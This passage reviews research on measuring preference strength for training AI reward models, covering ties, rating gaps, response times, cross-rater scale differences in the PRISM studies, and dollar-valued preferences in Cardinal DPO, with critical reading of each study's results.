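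If the assumption holds, finer labels reduce chance variation. If 80 per cent of people prefer A, a label that can only be 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.16. If annotators can also declare a tie, the same average could come from labels of 1 in 60 per cent of cases and 0.5 in the rest, which have a variance of 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any such set of labels, a reward model has no more opportunity to fit noise than it has with plain choices, and usually less.

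The researchers tested this on simulated labels. A large reward model estimated the share of people who would prefer each answer, and the researchers drew labels from those estimates so that the assumption held exactly. They then trained two small models and measured their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels available | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three, with ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
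| Five | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from allowing ties. A second experiment, which varied the proportion of ties among 32,768 comparisons, suggests that ties also improve the spacing of scores. Without ties, Gemma chose the right answer in 93.6 per cent of new pairs from the same dataset, but its average loss against the estimated shares was 6.48, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every answer the same score. Gemma had learned a good order, but the gaps between its scores were far too wide. When half of the comparisons were ties, its accuracy rose to 95.3 per cent and its loss fell to 0.58. Accuracy on RewardBench changed by only a point or two as the proportion of ties varied, as long as some pairs had a winner.

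In the medicine example, this loss can even reverse the order. If raters use the labels in the everyday sense, the average label is 0.75 for fixing the dose and 0.745 for fixing the spelling, so the rewards are 1.10 and 1.07. But raters who followed the proposed instructions would choose the strongest label for the spelling fix, not "slightly better", because they would know that nearly everyone prefers correct spelling. This would restore a large reward for it. The instructions define the labels by how many people prefer an answer, which gives them a common meaning but doesn't measure how much the difference matters.

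### Rating gaps without a separate reward model

In direct preference optimization (DPO), which does without a separate reward model, the score of an answer comes from how much more likely the language model makes it than the original model did. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add the difference between the two answers' ratings. Their first method uses the loss

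loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^−(learned gap − trust × rating gap)))

This has the same form as Llama 2's loss, but the margin depends on the rating gap. The developer sets how much to trust the ratings based on how accurate they are. With the right setting, the bound on the error depends on the smaller of the error from learning from comparisons alone and the error in the rating gaps. Bad ratings then do no lasting harm, but the developer has to know how bad they are or find out by trial.

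The second method adds a separate penalty to the ordinary DPO loss:

penalty = (rating gap − learned gap)² / (2 × variance of the ratings' errors)

The method assumes that rated gaps follow a bell curve around the true gap. Because the penalty is separate, developers can leave it out for pairs without ratings. The method makes a stronger assumption, but it needs much less data when rewards vary widely. Choices alone can barely distinguish a gap of 7 from a gap of 9, since the better answer wins at least 99.9 per cent of the time in both cases. For known methods that use only comparisons, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the largest reward, whereas with accurate rating gaps it grows much more slowly.

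The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against GPT-4 on two sets of questions, with a Claude model as the judge. The first method did best in three of the six tests and the second in two. To test the effect of bad ratings, they swapped the ratings of the chosen and rejected answers in up to 30 per cent of pairs. The first method quickly got worse with high trust but hardly changed with lower trust. The second method still beat ordinary DPO when half of the pairs had no ratings.

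Swapped ratings are a different problem from personal scales. In the theory, any departure from the true gap is error, even when the only cause is that a rater uses a different unit. If rater B's numbers are ten times rater A's, no single setting for how much to trust the ratings can suit both. UltraFeedback largely avoids this problem because it relies on an AI judge, but ratings from a team of human annotators would first need to be corrected for differences in how each person uses the scale.

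### Ranking response times within groups

People tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference. In a common psychological account, the drift–diffusion model, a person gathers evidence until the evidence for one option reaches a threshold. The evidence builds up faster when the difference between the options is larger. Response times are attractive to developers because annotation software can record them without asking an extra question.

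Seconds have a true zero and are the same length for everyone, but as a measure of preference they have the same problem as jurors' dollars. A cautious annotator has a higher threshold for deciding, and long answers take longer to read. One person might take 1.2 seconds over a strong preference and 2.3 over a weak one, while a slower person takes 12 and 23. Pooling their times would make the first person's weak preference look stronger than the second person's strong one.

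ResponseRank therefore compares response times only within groups where they should mean the same thing, such as one annotator's choices between texts of similar length. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and ignores the sizes of the differences in time. It then adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom. Training makes this ranking as likely as possible under the Plackett–Luce model, which fills the places from the top down. The probability that a comparison takes the next place is

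e^(its gap) / sum of e^(gap) over all comparisons not yet placed

Suppose the reward model gives the faster choice a gap of 1.7 and the slower one a gap of 0.5. The observed ranking then has a probability of 0.42, compared with 0.17 if the two choices were in the opposite order. The imaginary comparison has a gap of zero and ranks last, so the loss penalizes a reward model that scores the rejected answer higher, since that makes the gap negative. When a group has only one real comparison, the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

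Ranking the gaps between answers by size, without measuring them, can reveal how the answers are spaced. In the earlier example, four answers have qualities 1, 2, 4 and 8. The step from 4 to 8 is larger than the step from 1 to 4 on rater A's scale (4 points against 3), but smaller on rater C's square-root scale (4.1 against 5). Knowing which step is larger rules out one of the two scales. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 proof by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that, with a rich enough set of items and consistent judgments, the order of the differences determines the scale except for its unit and zero point.

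This is a much weaker assumption than a shared meaning for "much better". The ranks stay the same even if one annotator is ten times slower than another, or speeds up differently as preferences get stronger. But grouping does not resolve real differences in how annotators space the responses. If A and C both answer faster when they feel a larger difference, they will rank those two steps in opposite orders, and a single reward model can only fit a compromise between them.

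### Measuring spacing apart from order

A reward model can become more accurate about order without learning anything more about distance, so accuracy alone cannot show whether ResponseRank works as intended. Kaufmann and colleagues propose a second measure, the Pearson Distance Correlation. It takes random pairs of items, finds the absolute difference between their true values and between their predicted scores, and correlates the two:

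correlation of |true value of x − true value of y| with |score of x − score of y|

A value of 1 means that the predicted distances are proportional to the true ones, and 0 means that the predicted distances carry no information about the true ones. Changing the unit or adding a constant does not affect the value. If rater A's numbers are the true values, rater B's numbers score exactly 1 and rater C's numbers score 0.96 over the six pairs of different answers. Even with a score that high, C's spacing can reverse the choice between two language models, so small shortfalls may matter.

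The measure is designed to ignore direction. A model that scored the four answers −1, −2, −4 and −8 would also get 1, although it put every pair in the wrong order, so researchers need to report accuracy too. They also need the true values, which they have in simulations but not for people's opinions of chatbot answers.

### Simulated annotators and simulated robots

The first experiment used simulated items, true values, choices and response times. Each training set had 50 comparisons from five simulated groups with different response speeds. The researchers repeated the experiment 100 times. The table gives results both for choices and times without chance errors and for those generated by a drift–diffusion model. "Distance" is the Pearson Distance Correlation.

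| Method | Distance, no errors | Accuracy, no errors | Distance, drift–diffusion | Accuracy, drift–diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 0.53 | 77.7% | 0.50 | 76.3% |
| ResponseRank within groups | 0.67 | 82.1% | 0.56 | 77.7% |
| ResponseRank with all groups pooled | 0.42 | 73.3% | 0.33 | 69.9% |
| ResponseRank with shuffled times | 0.27 | 69.0% | 0.23 | 67.2% |
| Formula converting times into gaps | 0.23 | 64.2% | 0.37 | 71.4% |

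Response times improved both distance and order, but only when the method compared them within groups. In the paper's tables, the pooled version did clearly worse than comparisons alone, although the text describes it as slightly better. Comparisons alone scored well above zero on distance.

The last row shows how much accuracy is lost by assuming a common scale. The formula converts a time directly into a gap and ignores differences in speed. When the researchers gave every group the same speed and no errors, the formula was exactly right, and its distance score rose from 0.23 to 0.70. ResponseRank scored slightly lower under those conditions, at 0.66, but it avoided the formula's large loss of accuracy when the groups did not share a scale.

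Another experiment used simulated robots and a driving task. It involved no people or response times, and the strength signal was the true difference in reward between two short clips. The researchers trained reward models on 4,000 comparisons and then used them for reinforcement learning, with five runs per method. ResponseRank raised the average final reward from 5,084 to 5,345 for a running robot, from 21 to 168 for a swimming one and from 11.6 to 12.1 for merging into traffic. It lowered the reward from 2,532 to 2,364 for a walking robot. The runs varied so much that most of these differences could be chance. The swimming robot's average of 168 had a margin of error of about plus or minus 202.

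### Real annotators

The third experiment used MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between AI answers. Its 227 annotators chose an answer, said whether their preference was slight or clear, and gave further judgments and reasons. Four people judged each pair, but the researchers trained the reward models on only one person's choice per pair, as is usual. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 30 times with each strength signal.

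| Strength signal | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (comparisons only) | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Random | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| Response time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| Stated strength | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Agreement among four annotators | 80.0 | 55.6 |

Real response times were no more useful than random numbers. For a typical annotator, response time had a correlation of −0.08 with agreement and 0.47 with text length. The recorded time also included the time annotators spent making further judgments and writing their reasons. A simpler task that records only the time taken to choose might produce a better signal, but this experiment provides no evidence that it would.

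Using the stated strength of preferences raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers ranked these labels only within each annotator, so "clear" did not have to mean the same thing to different annotators. But two labels yield few rankings, and a third of the comparisons could not be paired with one that had a different label.

Agreement worked best, with a gain of 3 points. It also matched the final score of comparisons alone with about 30 per cent fewer pairs, but each pair needed four judgments instead of one, so it took nearly three times as many judgments in total. When the researchers instead used the same agreement scores as probabilities in the Bradley–Terry loss, much as Liu and colleagues suggest, the gain was only 0.5 points and could have been chance.

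The agreement score also includes how strongly raters say they prefer an answer. A clear preference counts as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, votes for the other answer count as negative, and the total is divided by four. In the medicine example, four slight preferences for the correct spelling give a score of 0.5. For the dose, two raters who notice the danger contribute 2 points and two who guess cancel each other out, which also gives 0.5. If a slight preference counted as 0.25, the dose would rank higher, and if it counted as 0.75, the spelling would. Kaufmann and colleagues tried both weights and found that the benchmark scores hardly changed.

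## Scores from people in many countries: comparing and averaging across raters

ResponseRank works within each annotator's own choices, so it doesn't need to compare the strength of one person's preference with another's. But checking whether a chatbot serves people in one country as well as people in another requires comparing scores between raters, and so does averaging scores to find the best model for everybody.

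### A slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect"

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. Of these, 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and gave 68,371 scores.

Each participant wrote an opening message, then rated answers from up to four models by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" for each one. The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people would not anchor on their earlier numbers. The conversation then continued with the model they had rated highest. The researchers encouraged controversial subjects and gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted people's own opinions. They preferred a slider to a plain choice partly because ratings can be turned into a ranking but not the reverse, though they acknowledged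 that ratings are harder to compare between people.

The scores bunch at 1 and 100, the ends of the slider, and at 50, where it starts, so some of the 50s probably come from people who never moved it.

Different participants sometimes sent the same message and received the same answer. In 40 such cases, the highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. Eight people who said hello got the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and gave it scores from 21 to 100. Three people asked whether God exists, got the answer "yes", and scored it 71, 17 and 17. The scores for the answer about God could easily reflect real disagreement, but it is hard to believe that people disagree so much about a greeting.

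When the same participant scored identical answers, the scores differed by only 5.8 points on average, with a median difference of 1 point. This probably understates how much a person's scores drift over time, because in nearly all of these 44 cases the identical answers were on the screen together. The larger difference between participants may partly reflect context, since each person saw the greeting beside different answers.

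### Strict raters and dissatisfied ones

Kirk and colleagues illustrate the main difficulty with an optimist and a pessimist. In a slightly adapted version of their example, both prefer the first of two answers, but the optimist scores the answers 75 and 70 while the pessimist scores them 20 and 5, and this pattern repeats in every conversation. The pessimist may just use the lower part of the slider, or may belong to a community whose questions the models answer badly. Either would produce the same scores, so the scores alone are not enough to determine which is true. The jury researchers had the same problem when women gave higher punishment ratings than men.

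The usual correction is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. In the example below, two raters each score three models.

| | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, original | 52 | 50 | 48 |
| Rater 2, original | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Average, original | 36 | 50 | 64 |
| Rater 1, standardised | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
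| Rater 2, standardised | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Average, standardised | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R is clearly best on the original scores, and all three models tie after standardising. The tie is fair if Rater 1 has strong opinions but barely moves the slider. If Rater 1 finds the models almost equally good, standardising has inflated a four-point difference until it cancels a 60-point one.

Standardising also sets every rater's average to zero. A country where people dislike all the models then looks the same as one where people love them all, which hides a difference a developer might be looking for.

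In PRISM, models ranked in the same order whether their original or standardised scores were averaged (rank correlation 1.0). This is expected because each participant rated about 14 of the 21 models, picked at random, so strict and lenient raters were spread across all the models. The matching rankings don't show whether participants who gave low scores were dissatisfied.

For their main ranking, the researchers converted each person's scores for the answers to one message into wins and losses, counting scores within 5 points of each other as ties. They recommend a margin of 5 to 10 points, based on cases where one person rated identical answers. Comparing pairs of scores removes the effect of a rater's general strictness, which shifts both scores. But because of the margin, the results still depend partly on how each rater uses the scale. Rater 1 in the table would tie all three models,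 while every comparison between Rater 2's scores would be a win or a loss.

The resulting ranking depended on who took part. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama 2 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Differences in how strictly people rate cannot explain these shifts, but chance and differences in what people talked about might. When the researchers drew random groups of 100 participants, the order of the better models varied considerably between groups.

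Looking back, Kirk and colleagues thought it might have been better to have participants rank the answers, both rank and rate them, or say what they would pay for them. Having everyone rate some of the same answers would show how strict each rater is only if those answers were equally good for everyone, which is plausible for a greeting but not for an opinion on abortion. Giving raters example answers with scores has the same weakness.

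### The same people two years later

In the follow-up *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided part of the problem by having every participant judge every model. They invited back 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, and used the PRISM data to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One learned from everyone's pooled preferences. The other also learned a short numerical code for each participant, which adjusted its answers to that person. Each participant compared these two versions with the original Llama model and with a model given a written description of that participant.

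Participants talked to all four models side by side, then rated each conversation from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and ranked the models. A strict rater gives all four models lower scores, so the comparison between models does not depend on why that rater is strict. The analysis also allowed each participant a separate general level of scoring, but not a separate spacing between scores.

On the 100-point scale, the individually adjusted model scored 5.8 points above the untrained one and the pooled model 4.3 points above, while the model with a description scored 3.6 points below. The rankings gave the same order, but only the ratings showed a significant difference between the two trained models. Most of the gain therefore came from pooling preferences from many countries. Some of that gain was due to the trained models writing longer answers, which people favoured. The pooled model's lead shrank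 sharply once the researchers adjusted for length.

Individuals were less consistent than the averages. The model a person rated highest came first only 68.8 per cent of the time in the ranking that person gave a moment before or after. The correlation between the two orders was 0.57, so they agreed on a little under four pairs in five.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to act as each participant, read that person's conversations and rank the models. The models' overall popularity, as estimated from GPT-4o's rankings, correlated at 0.99 with estimates from the human rankings. But GPT-4o identified a given person's favourite only 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

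### When relabelling reverses an average

As with raters A and C earlier, the spacing of a scale can decide which model has the higher average, even if everyone uses the scale in the same way. Suppose four people rate two models on a five-point scale. Model X gets 3, 3, 3 and 3, and model Y gets 1, 1, 4 and 5, so X has the higher average, 3 against 2.75. But if a good answer is worth far more than a mediocre one, so that the five points should count as 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10, the same ratings put Y ahead by 4.5 to 3.

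The reason becomes clear from the share of ratings that reach each point.

| Point on the scale | X's ratings at or above it | Y's ratings at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 25% |

An average can be built up from these shares:

average = value of lowest point + sum of (step up to each point × share at or above it)

With steps of 1, this gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for X and 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.75 for Y. X gains more from the two lower steps and Y from the two upper ones. If the lower steps are worth 1 each, Y scores higher than X when the upper steps are worth more than 1.33 each, so a developer who ranks X higher is assuming that they are worth less.

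If one model's share of ratings at or above each point is never lower than another's, and is higher for at least one point, it will have the higher average under any relabelling that keeps the points in order. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. For instance, a model with ratings of 3, 3, 4 and 5 dominates X, so its average is higher however large the steps between points are. If the shares cross, as they do for X and Y, making one step large enough will always put the model with the lower average ahead.

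Dominance still assumes that all raters mean the same thing by each point. Suppose one rater gives model V a 2 and model W a 4, while another gives V a 5 and W a 2. V's ratings (2 and 5) dominate W's (2 and 4). But if a point means ten times as much to the first rater as to the second, W's lead of two points with the first outweighs V's lead of three with the second.

In the 2024 study, Kirk and colleagues used dominance to compare ways of choosing a panel. They simulated panels, picked the model each panel rated highest on average, and checked how the wider group had rated that model. For the US sample, panels of 100 men gave worse results, by dominance, than panels of 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Panels of 100 white participants appeared to do better for the sample as a whole but worse for its non-white members, a difference not visible in the overall average.

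These comparisons use the distribution of average ratings, so their results would hold if the averages were relabelled but could change if the slider were relabelled before averaging. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using how often people picked a model when they saw it, which doesn't depend on how they use the scale, and found similar results. Even the most popular model in the US sample was picked only 45 per cent of the time.

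### The dispute over happiness surveys

Economists have argued about the same problem in happiness surveys. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang applied the dominance condition to comparisons of average happiness between groups. They treated answers such as "very happy" and "pretty happy" as ranges on a hidden continuous scale, so people who give the same answer may differ in how happy they are. This makes the condition much harder to meet. Even if one group's answers dominate another's, the happiest members of the second group may be happy enough to make its true average higher.

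Bond and Lang concluded that survey data are unlikely ever to meet the condition. In nine prominent areas of happiness research, they reversed the standard results using relabellings they considered plausible. They also tested the assumption that different groups turn happiness into answers in the same way, and consistently rejected it.

Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald defended such numbers in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022). They used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in three countries over several decades. People who gave low scores to their job, their relationship or their neighbourhood were more likely to leave it later, and the chance of leaving rose by roughly the same amount with each point lower on the scale. A single score also predicted behaviour better than a set of economic and social facts about the person.

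This is strong evidence that the numbers carry information. It also gives some support to equal spacing, because the steps are about the same size when measured by the chance of leaving. It does not refute Bond and Lang, who asked about happiness itself, because a curved relabelling of happiness would make its relationship with leaving curved as well. And a relationship that holds within several countries does not show that a 6 in one country means the same as a 6 in another.

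Developers could look for a similar link between ratings and behaviour, such as whether people stop using a chatbot after answers they rate poorly. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues recorded which model each participant spoke to first after the opening answers and how much they wrote to each model. These signals were not much use, as they matched the top model in people's stated preferences only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time. But attention during a single session is a much weaker sign of dissatisfaction than quitting a job.

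### Longer scales and ways of pooling

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how the length of a scale and the method of pooling ratings affect training. The 1,095 participants, in the United States and Germany, used five-point scales to rate a language model's answers to prompts about gender for toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and their ratings differed in 85 per cent of cases.

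Men rated the answers as less toxic and less stereotyped than women did, but their ratings did not differ significantly from women's on the other three questions. If men generally chose lower numbers, all five of their ratings should have been lower. Asking several questions can therefore rule out the simplest kind of difference in scale use, though men may still have a higher threshold for calling something "toxic".

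Whatever causes these differences, they carry over into models trained on the ratings. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings wrote less toxic answers than models trained on men's. Liberal participants rated emotional awareness more strictly than conservative participants did, and models trained on liberals' ratings showed more emotional awareness.

The researchers then trained seven language models on different versions of the toxicity ratings, and GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' new answers. The table shows the average change compared with no training.

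| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale, every rating kept | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings dropped | −0.198 |
| Five-point scale, average for each answer | −0.229 |
| Five-point scale, majority vote | −0.158 |
| Five-point scale, one rater per answer | −0.146 |
| Five-point scale, only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

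Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 22 per cent more than training on two-point ratings. The researchers created the two-point ratings afterwards by merging points on the five-point scale, so the result shows what training loses when developers discard detail. People offered only two options might have answered differently, and dropping the neutral ratings also left less data for training.

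Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating worked 53 per cent better than a majority vote, and conclude that disagreement between raters is a signal worth preserving. But averaging did almost as well, even though an average does not preserve disagreement. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as 1, 3 and 5. Unlike a majority vote, an average gives the minority some influence. If two people rate an answer 1 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority vote is 1, while the average rounds to 2.

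Averaging the ratings worked clearly better than using one rater, presumably because it reduces chance error. This comparison is the cleanest, since both methods leave one rating per answer. Requiring full agreement did worst, but it also removed about 85 per cent of the answers, so the lack of data may explain much of the result.

Lower toxicity is also a narrow test of pooling ratings. A single AI judge evaluated all the new answers by one standard, so the result cannot show whether each group, such as women, men, Americans or Germans, was more satisfied with the models.

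### Choosing answers that divide people less

Averaging can favour an answer that some people love and others hate. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, propose a more cautious way to choose among several answers to a prompt. In place of the average rating, they use

cautious value = −(1/β) × log(average of e^(−β × rating))

where a higher β gives more weight to low ratings. With β = 1, model X from the earlier example keeps its value of 3, while model Y falls from 2.75 to 1.66 because two people gave it a 1.

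Caution makes the choice less sensitive to the top of the scale but more sensitive to the bottom. If the five points count as 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10, Y's average rises above X's, but its cautious value is still only 1.69. If they count as 2.8, 2.9, 3, 6 and 10, so that a 1 is hardly worse than a 3, Y's cautious value is 3.47 and Y wins. The unit also matters, because multiplying all ratings by 10 has the same effect on the choice as making β ten times as large.

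One version of the method picks the answer with the least disagreement among those whose cautious value is close to the best. Five people rated each answer from 0 to 10. This version's picks had an average rating of 8.08, against 7.56 for a baseline that picked the answer with the highest average score. The standard deviation between raters fell from 0.67 to 0.55. The gain in average rating was larger, 0.72 points, on the fifth of prompts where people disagreed most.

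To check whether these conclusions depended on treating ratings as quantities, Zou and colleagues converted the ratings into wins, ties and losses. A rater contributed 1 if they scored the method's answer above the baseline's, ½ if they scored the two equally and 0 otherwise. The method counted as better on a prompt if the average across raters was above ½.

| Prompts | Measure | Method better | Same | Method worse |
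|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | Ratings | 259 | 166 | 75 |
| All 500 | Wins | 249 | 173 | 78 |
| 100 with most disagreement | Ratings | 36 | 53 | 11 |
| 100 with most disagreement | Wins | 34 | 50 | 16 |

The conclusions hardly changed. This check is useful because a win does not depend on a rater's unit or spacing. If the same four people rated models X and Y, each model wins twice, and the result is a tie on any labelling. But the wins were derived from existing ratings, and people who choose between two answers directly may reverse their earlier order, as the experiments with Alpaca's answers showed.

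The conversion also does not change how DARC measures disagreement, which is by the spread of an answer's ratings. A strict and a lenient rater will produce a spread even if they have the same opinion. If the same people rate every candidate, this adds a similar amount to each candidate's spread and has little effect on the choice. But if different people rate different candidates, DARC may reject an answer only because its raters used the scale differently from one another.

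## Asking annotators what an improvement is worth in dollars

Counting wins removes personal scales from a comparison of two models, but it gives a narrow win the same weight as an overwhelming one. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that developers need to know how large each improvement is, and they propose measuring it in dollars. Their annotators stated the most they would pay to get the better of two answers, so an annotator could value one improvement at 100 times another. However, the mock jurors disagreed more in dollars than on any other scale.

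### Identical comparisons, different best models

Suppose that models A and B give different answers to only three prompts. A is better by 1 unit on each of the first two. B is better on the third, by 5 units in one scenario and by 1 unit in another.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Better model overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | A by 1 | A by 1 | B by 5 | B, by 3 |
| Case 2 | A by 1 | A by 1 | B by 1 | A, by 1 |
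| Comparisons in both cases | A wins | A wins | B wins | Unknown |

A developer who picks the model with more wins will choose A, which is right in case 2 and wrong in case 1. In a starker example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model corrects dangerous medical advice, an improvement worth 100 units, and the other has better style on two prompts, worth 0.2 units each.

Their proof turns such examples into a general result:

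1. A developer has a single preference over whole models, which also determines the better answer to each prompt.
2. Two developers can agree on the better answer to every prompt but prefer different models, because they care about different prompts.
3. Comparisons record only the better answer to each prompt, so both developers supply the same data.
4. Given the same data and the same models to choose from, a training method returns the same model to both.

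That model is wrong for one of the developers, no matter how many comparisons they collect. Tossing a coin to choose the model would be right half the time for each developer. The result therefore shows that no method can always find the best model, but not that existing methods usually miss it.

The proof covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and other questions about order could settle the choice. The developer could ask which model is better overall, or whether A's two improvements together matter more than B's one. Asking which single improvement matters most would not be enough, because B's could be the largest at 1.5 units and still be worth less than A's total of 2. But comparing whole models soon becomes impractical. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that someone might need weeks to decide between two chatbots.

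The proof also assumes that the same comparison always has the same outcome. If people's choices vary, the share who choose an answer can reveal the size of the gap between the two answers, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Whitfill and Slocum reply that the same share of people could choose an answer that corrects a spelling mistake as one that corrects dangerous medical advice, and that most datasets have only one vote per pair.

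They tracked the loss on 100 comparisons during direct preference optimization (DPO) to check whether training trades some prompts off against others. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27 per cent of the comparisons ended higher than it started.

### Adding across prompts and people

The totals in the table assume that improvements on different prompts add up. Whitfill and Slocum derive this from standard axioms of decision theory, under which an improvement on one prompt has the same value whatever the model does on the others. That may not be true of a chatbot, because a single dangerous answer could destroy a user's trust and make good style elsewhere worth little. The impossibility result does not depend on additivity, because the two developers in the proof would still supply the same data if we also allowed more complicated preferences.

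Their second theorem states that developers will always find the best available model if they have accurate payments for every pair of answers, fit rewards to those payments and maximise the average reward. The theorem also requires a dollar to be worth the same to annotators however much they have already spent.

Both theorems concern a single preference, which Whitfill and Slocum take to be the developer's, but their dataset combines payments from five people.

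### Five annotators and 25,000 pairs

The dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 pairs of answers from two existing collections of chatbot conversations. The annotators were undergraduates and experienced freelancers who earned about $15 an hour. They ranked the answers in each pair, then entered the most they would happily pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. They did not actually have to pay these amounts. They reported that naming a sum made each judgment about 6 to 10 per cent slower.

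A diagram in the paper describes payments from a fixed budget covering all the prompts, but the conclusion lists fixed budgets as an idea for future work. The researchers also tried other versions of the question. In one, they set the value of a reference improvement at 1 and asked annotators to value the others relative to it. The reference gave annotators a modulus, which jurors lack. The final dataset mixes dollar values with these relative values.

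Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by the standard deviation of those payments to allow for personal scales. They justify this with a proof that multiplying all the rewards by a constant does not change which model is best. But the proof concerns one person's rewards, and here each annotator has a different constant. Suppose one annotator would pay $10, $20 and $30 for three medical corrections, and another would pay 10, 20 and 30 cents for three spelling corrections. Division turns both sets of payments into 1.22, 2.45 and 3.67, which removes the hundredfold difference between them.

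This would matter less if each annotator received a random mixture of pairs. The paper does not explain how the researchers assigned pairs to annotators, and only one annotator valued each pair in the training data. Dividing by the standard deviation also does not remove differences in spacing, like those between raters A and C.

The paper describes no rule for removing or limiting extreme payments, though a single one can greatly change an annotator's scale. If someone names $1, $2, $3 and $4, the scaled value of the $4 payment is 3.58. If the same person also names $100 for a fifth pair, that value falls to 0.10.

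The annotators had a "congruence" of about 67 per cent on a small separate set of pairs, but the paper does not define the term. If it means how often two annotators preferred the same answer, the figure is similar to the 63 per cent agreement that Bansal and colleagues found for comparisons. It would then measure only agreement on order, and two annotators who always prefer the same answer can still name very different sums. The annotators also earned bonuses for congruence, which gave them a reason to guess what the others would say.

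The payments seem to separate large improvements from small ones. In a high-value example, worth 6.34, a user asked about common data structures. One answer listed several, and the other was a spreadsheet error message. In a low-value example, worth 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" adequately.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley–Terry model because their distribution has a sharper peak than a logistic curve. This misreads the model, which uses the logistic curve to describe chance variation in people's choices between two particular answers. The gaps between answers can have any distribution across pairs.

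### Training on the payments

The researchers' training method, Cardinal DPO (CDPO), replaces the usual DPO loss with

loss = (learned gap − payment)²

When several raters give payments for the same pair, the best reward gap for the model to learn is the average payment, counting payments for the other answer as negative. This could correct the order in the medicine example. Suppose raters who notice the dangerous dose would pay $50 for the safe one, and everyone else would pay $1 for whichever answer they choose. Half of the raters notice the dose and the others' guesses cancel out, so the average payment for fixing the dose is $25, compared with $0.98 for fixing the spelling. Fixing the dose ranks higher as long as the raters who notice it would pay more than $1.96.

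The most direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for annotators to say which model they preferred overall. The same annotators also chose the better answer to each prompt and said how much the improvement was worth in dollars. Across 401 cases, CDPO favoured the preferred model 90.3 per cent of the time and DPO did so 83.3 per cent of the time. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.7 per cent of the time and DPO 33.3 per cent. A tie counts as correct for both methods, so these figures imply that CDPO alone was right in 32 cases, DPO alone was right in four, and 12 were ties.

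This is good evidence that a person's payments help predict which model they choose, and it does not require a common scale. But the annotators may have added up their own payments before naming a favourite. The researchers also piloted several designs and expanded one that gave promising results, which can exaggerate an effect.

A simulation avoided human error by taking the size of each preference from an existing reward model. In it, CDPO achieved a 50 per cent higher average reward than DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. This indicates how much accurate magnitudes could improve training, but the simulation did not test whether people can provide them.

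In the third experiment, the researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the human payments.

| Test | DPO (choices) | CDPO (payments) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer ranked higher, new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance according to Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
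| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Both methods performed close to chance on new pairs overall. CDPO did somewhat better on pairs with larger payments and worse on style, as one would expect if the payments direct training towards more important differences.

Whitfill and Slocum describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55 per cent more wins, but the gain is only 2.1 percentage points, and they give no margin of error. If they used the benchmark's usual 500 questions, that is about ten extra wins, which could be due to chance.

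The strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, β, had a larger effect than the payments. The table uses β = 0.1. At 0.01, accuracy on new pairs was 50 per cent for DPO and 65 per cent for CDPO. At 0.25, both scored 34 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. CDPO was never worse on this measure, but its advantage is hard to estimate when the results vary this much with β.

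### Payments as expressions of attitude

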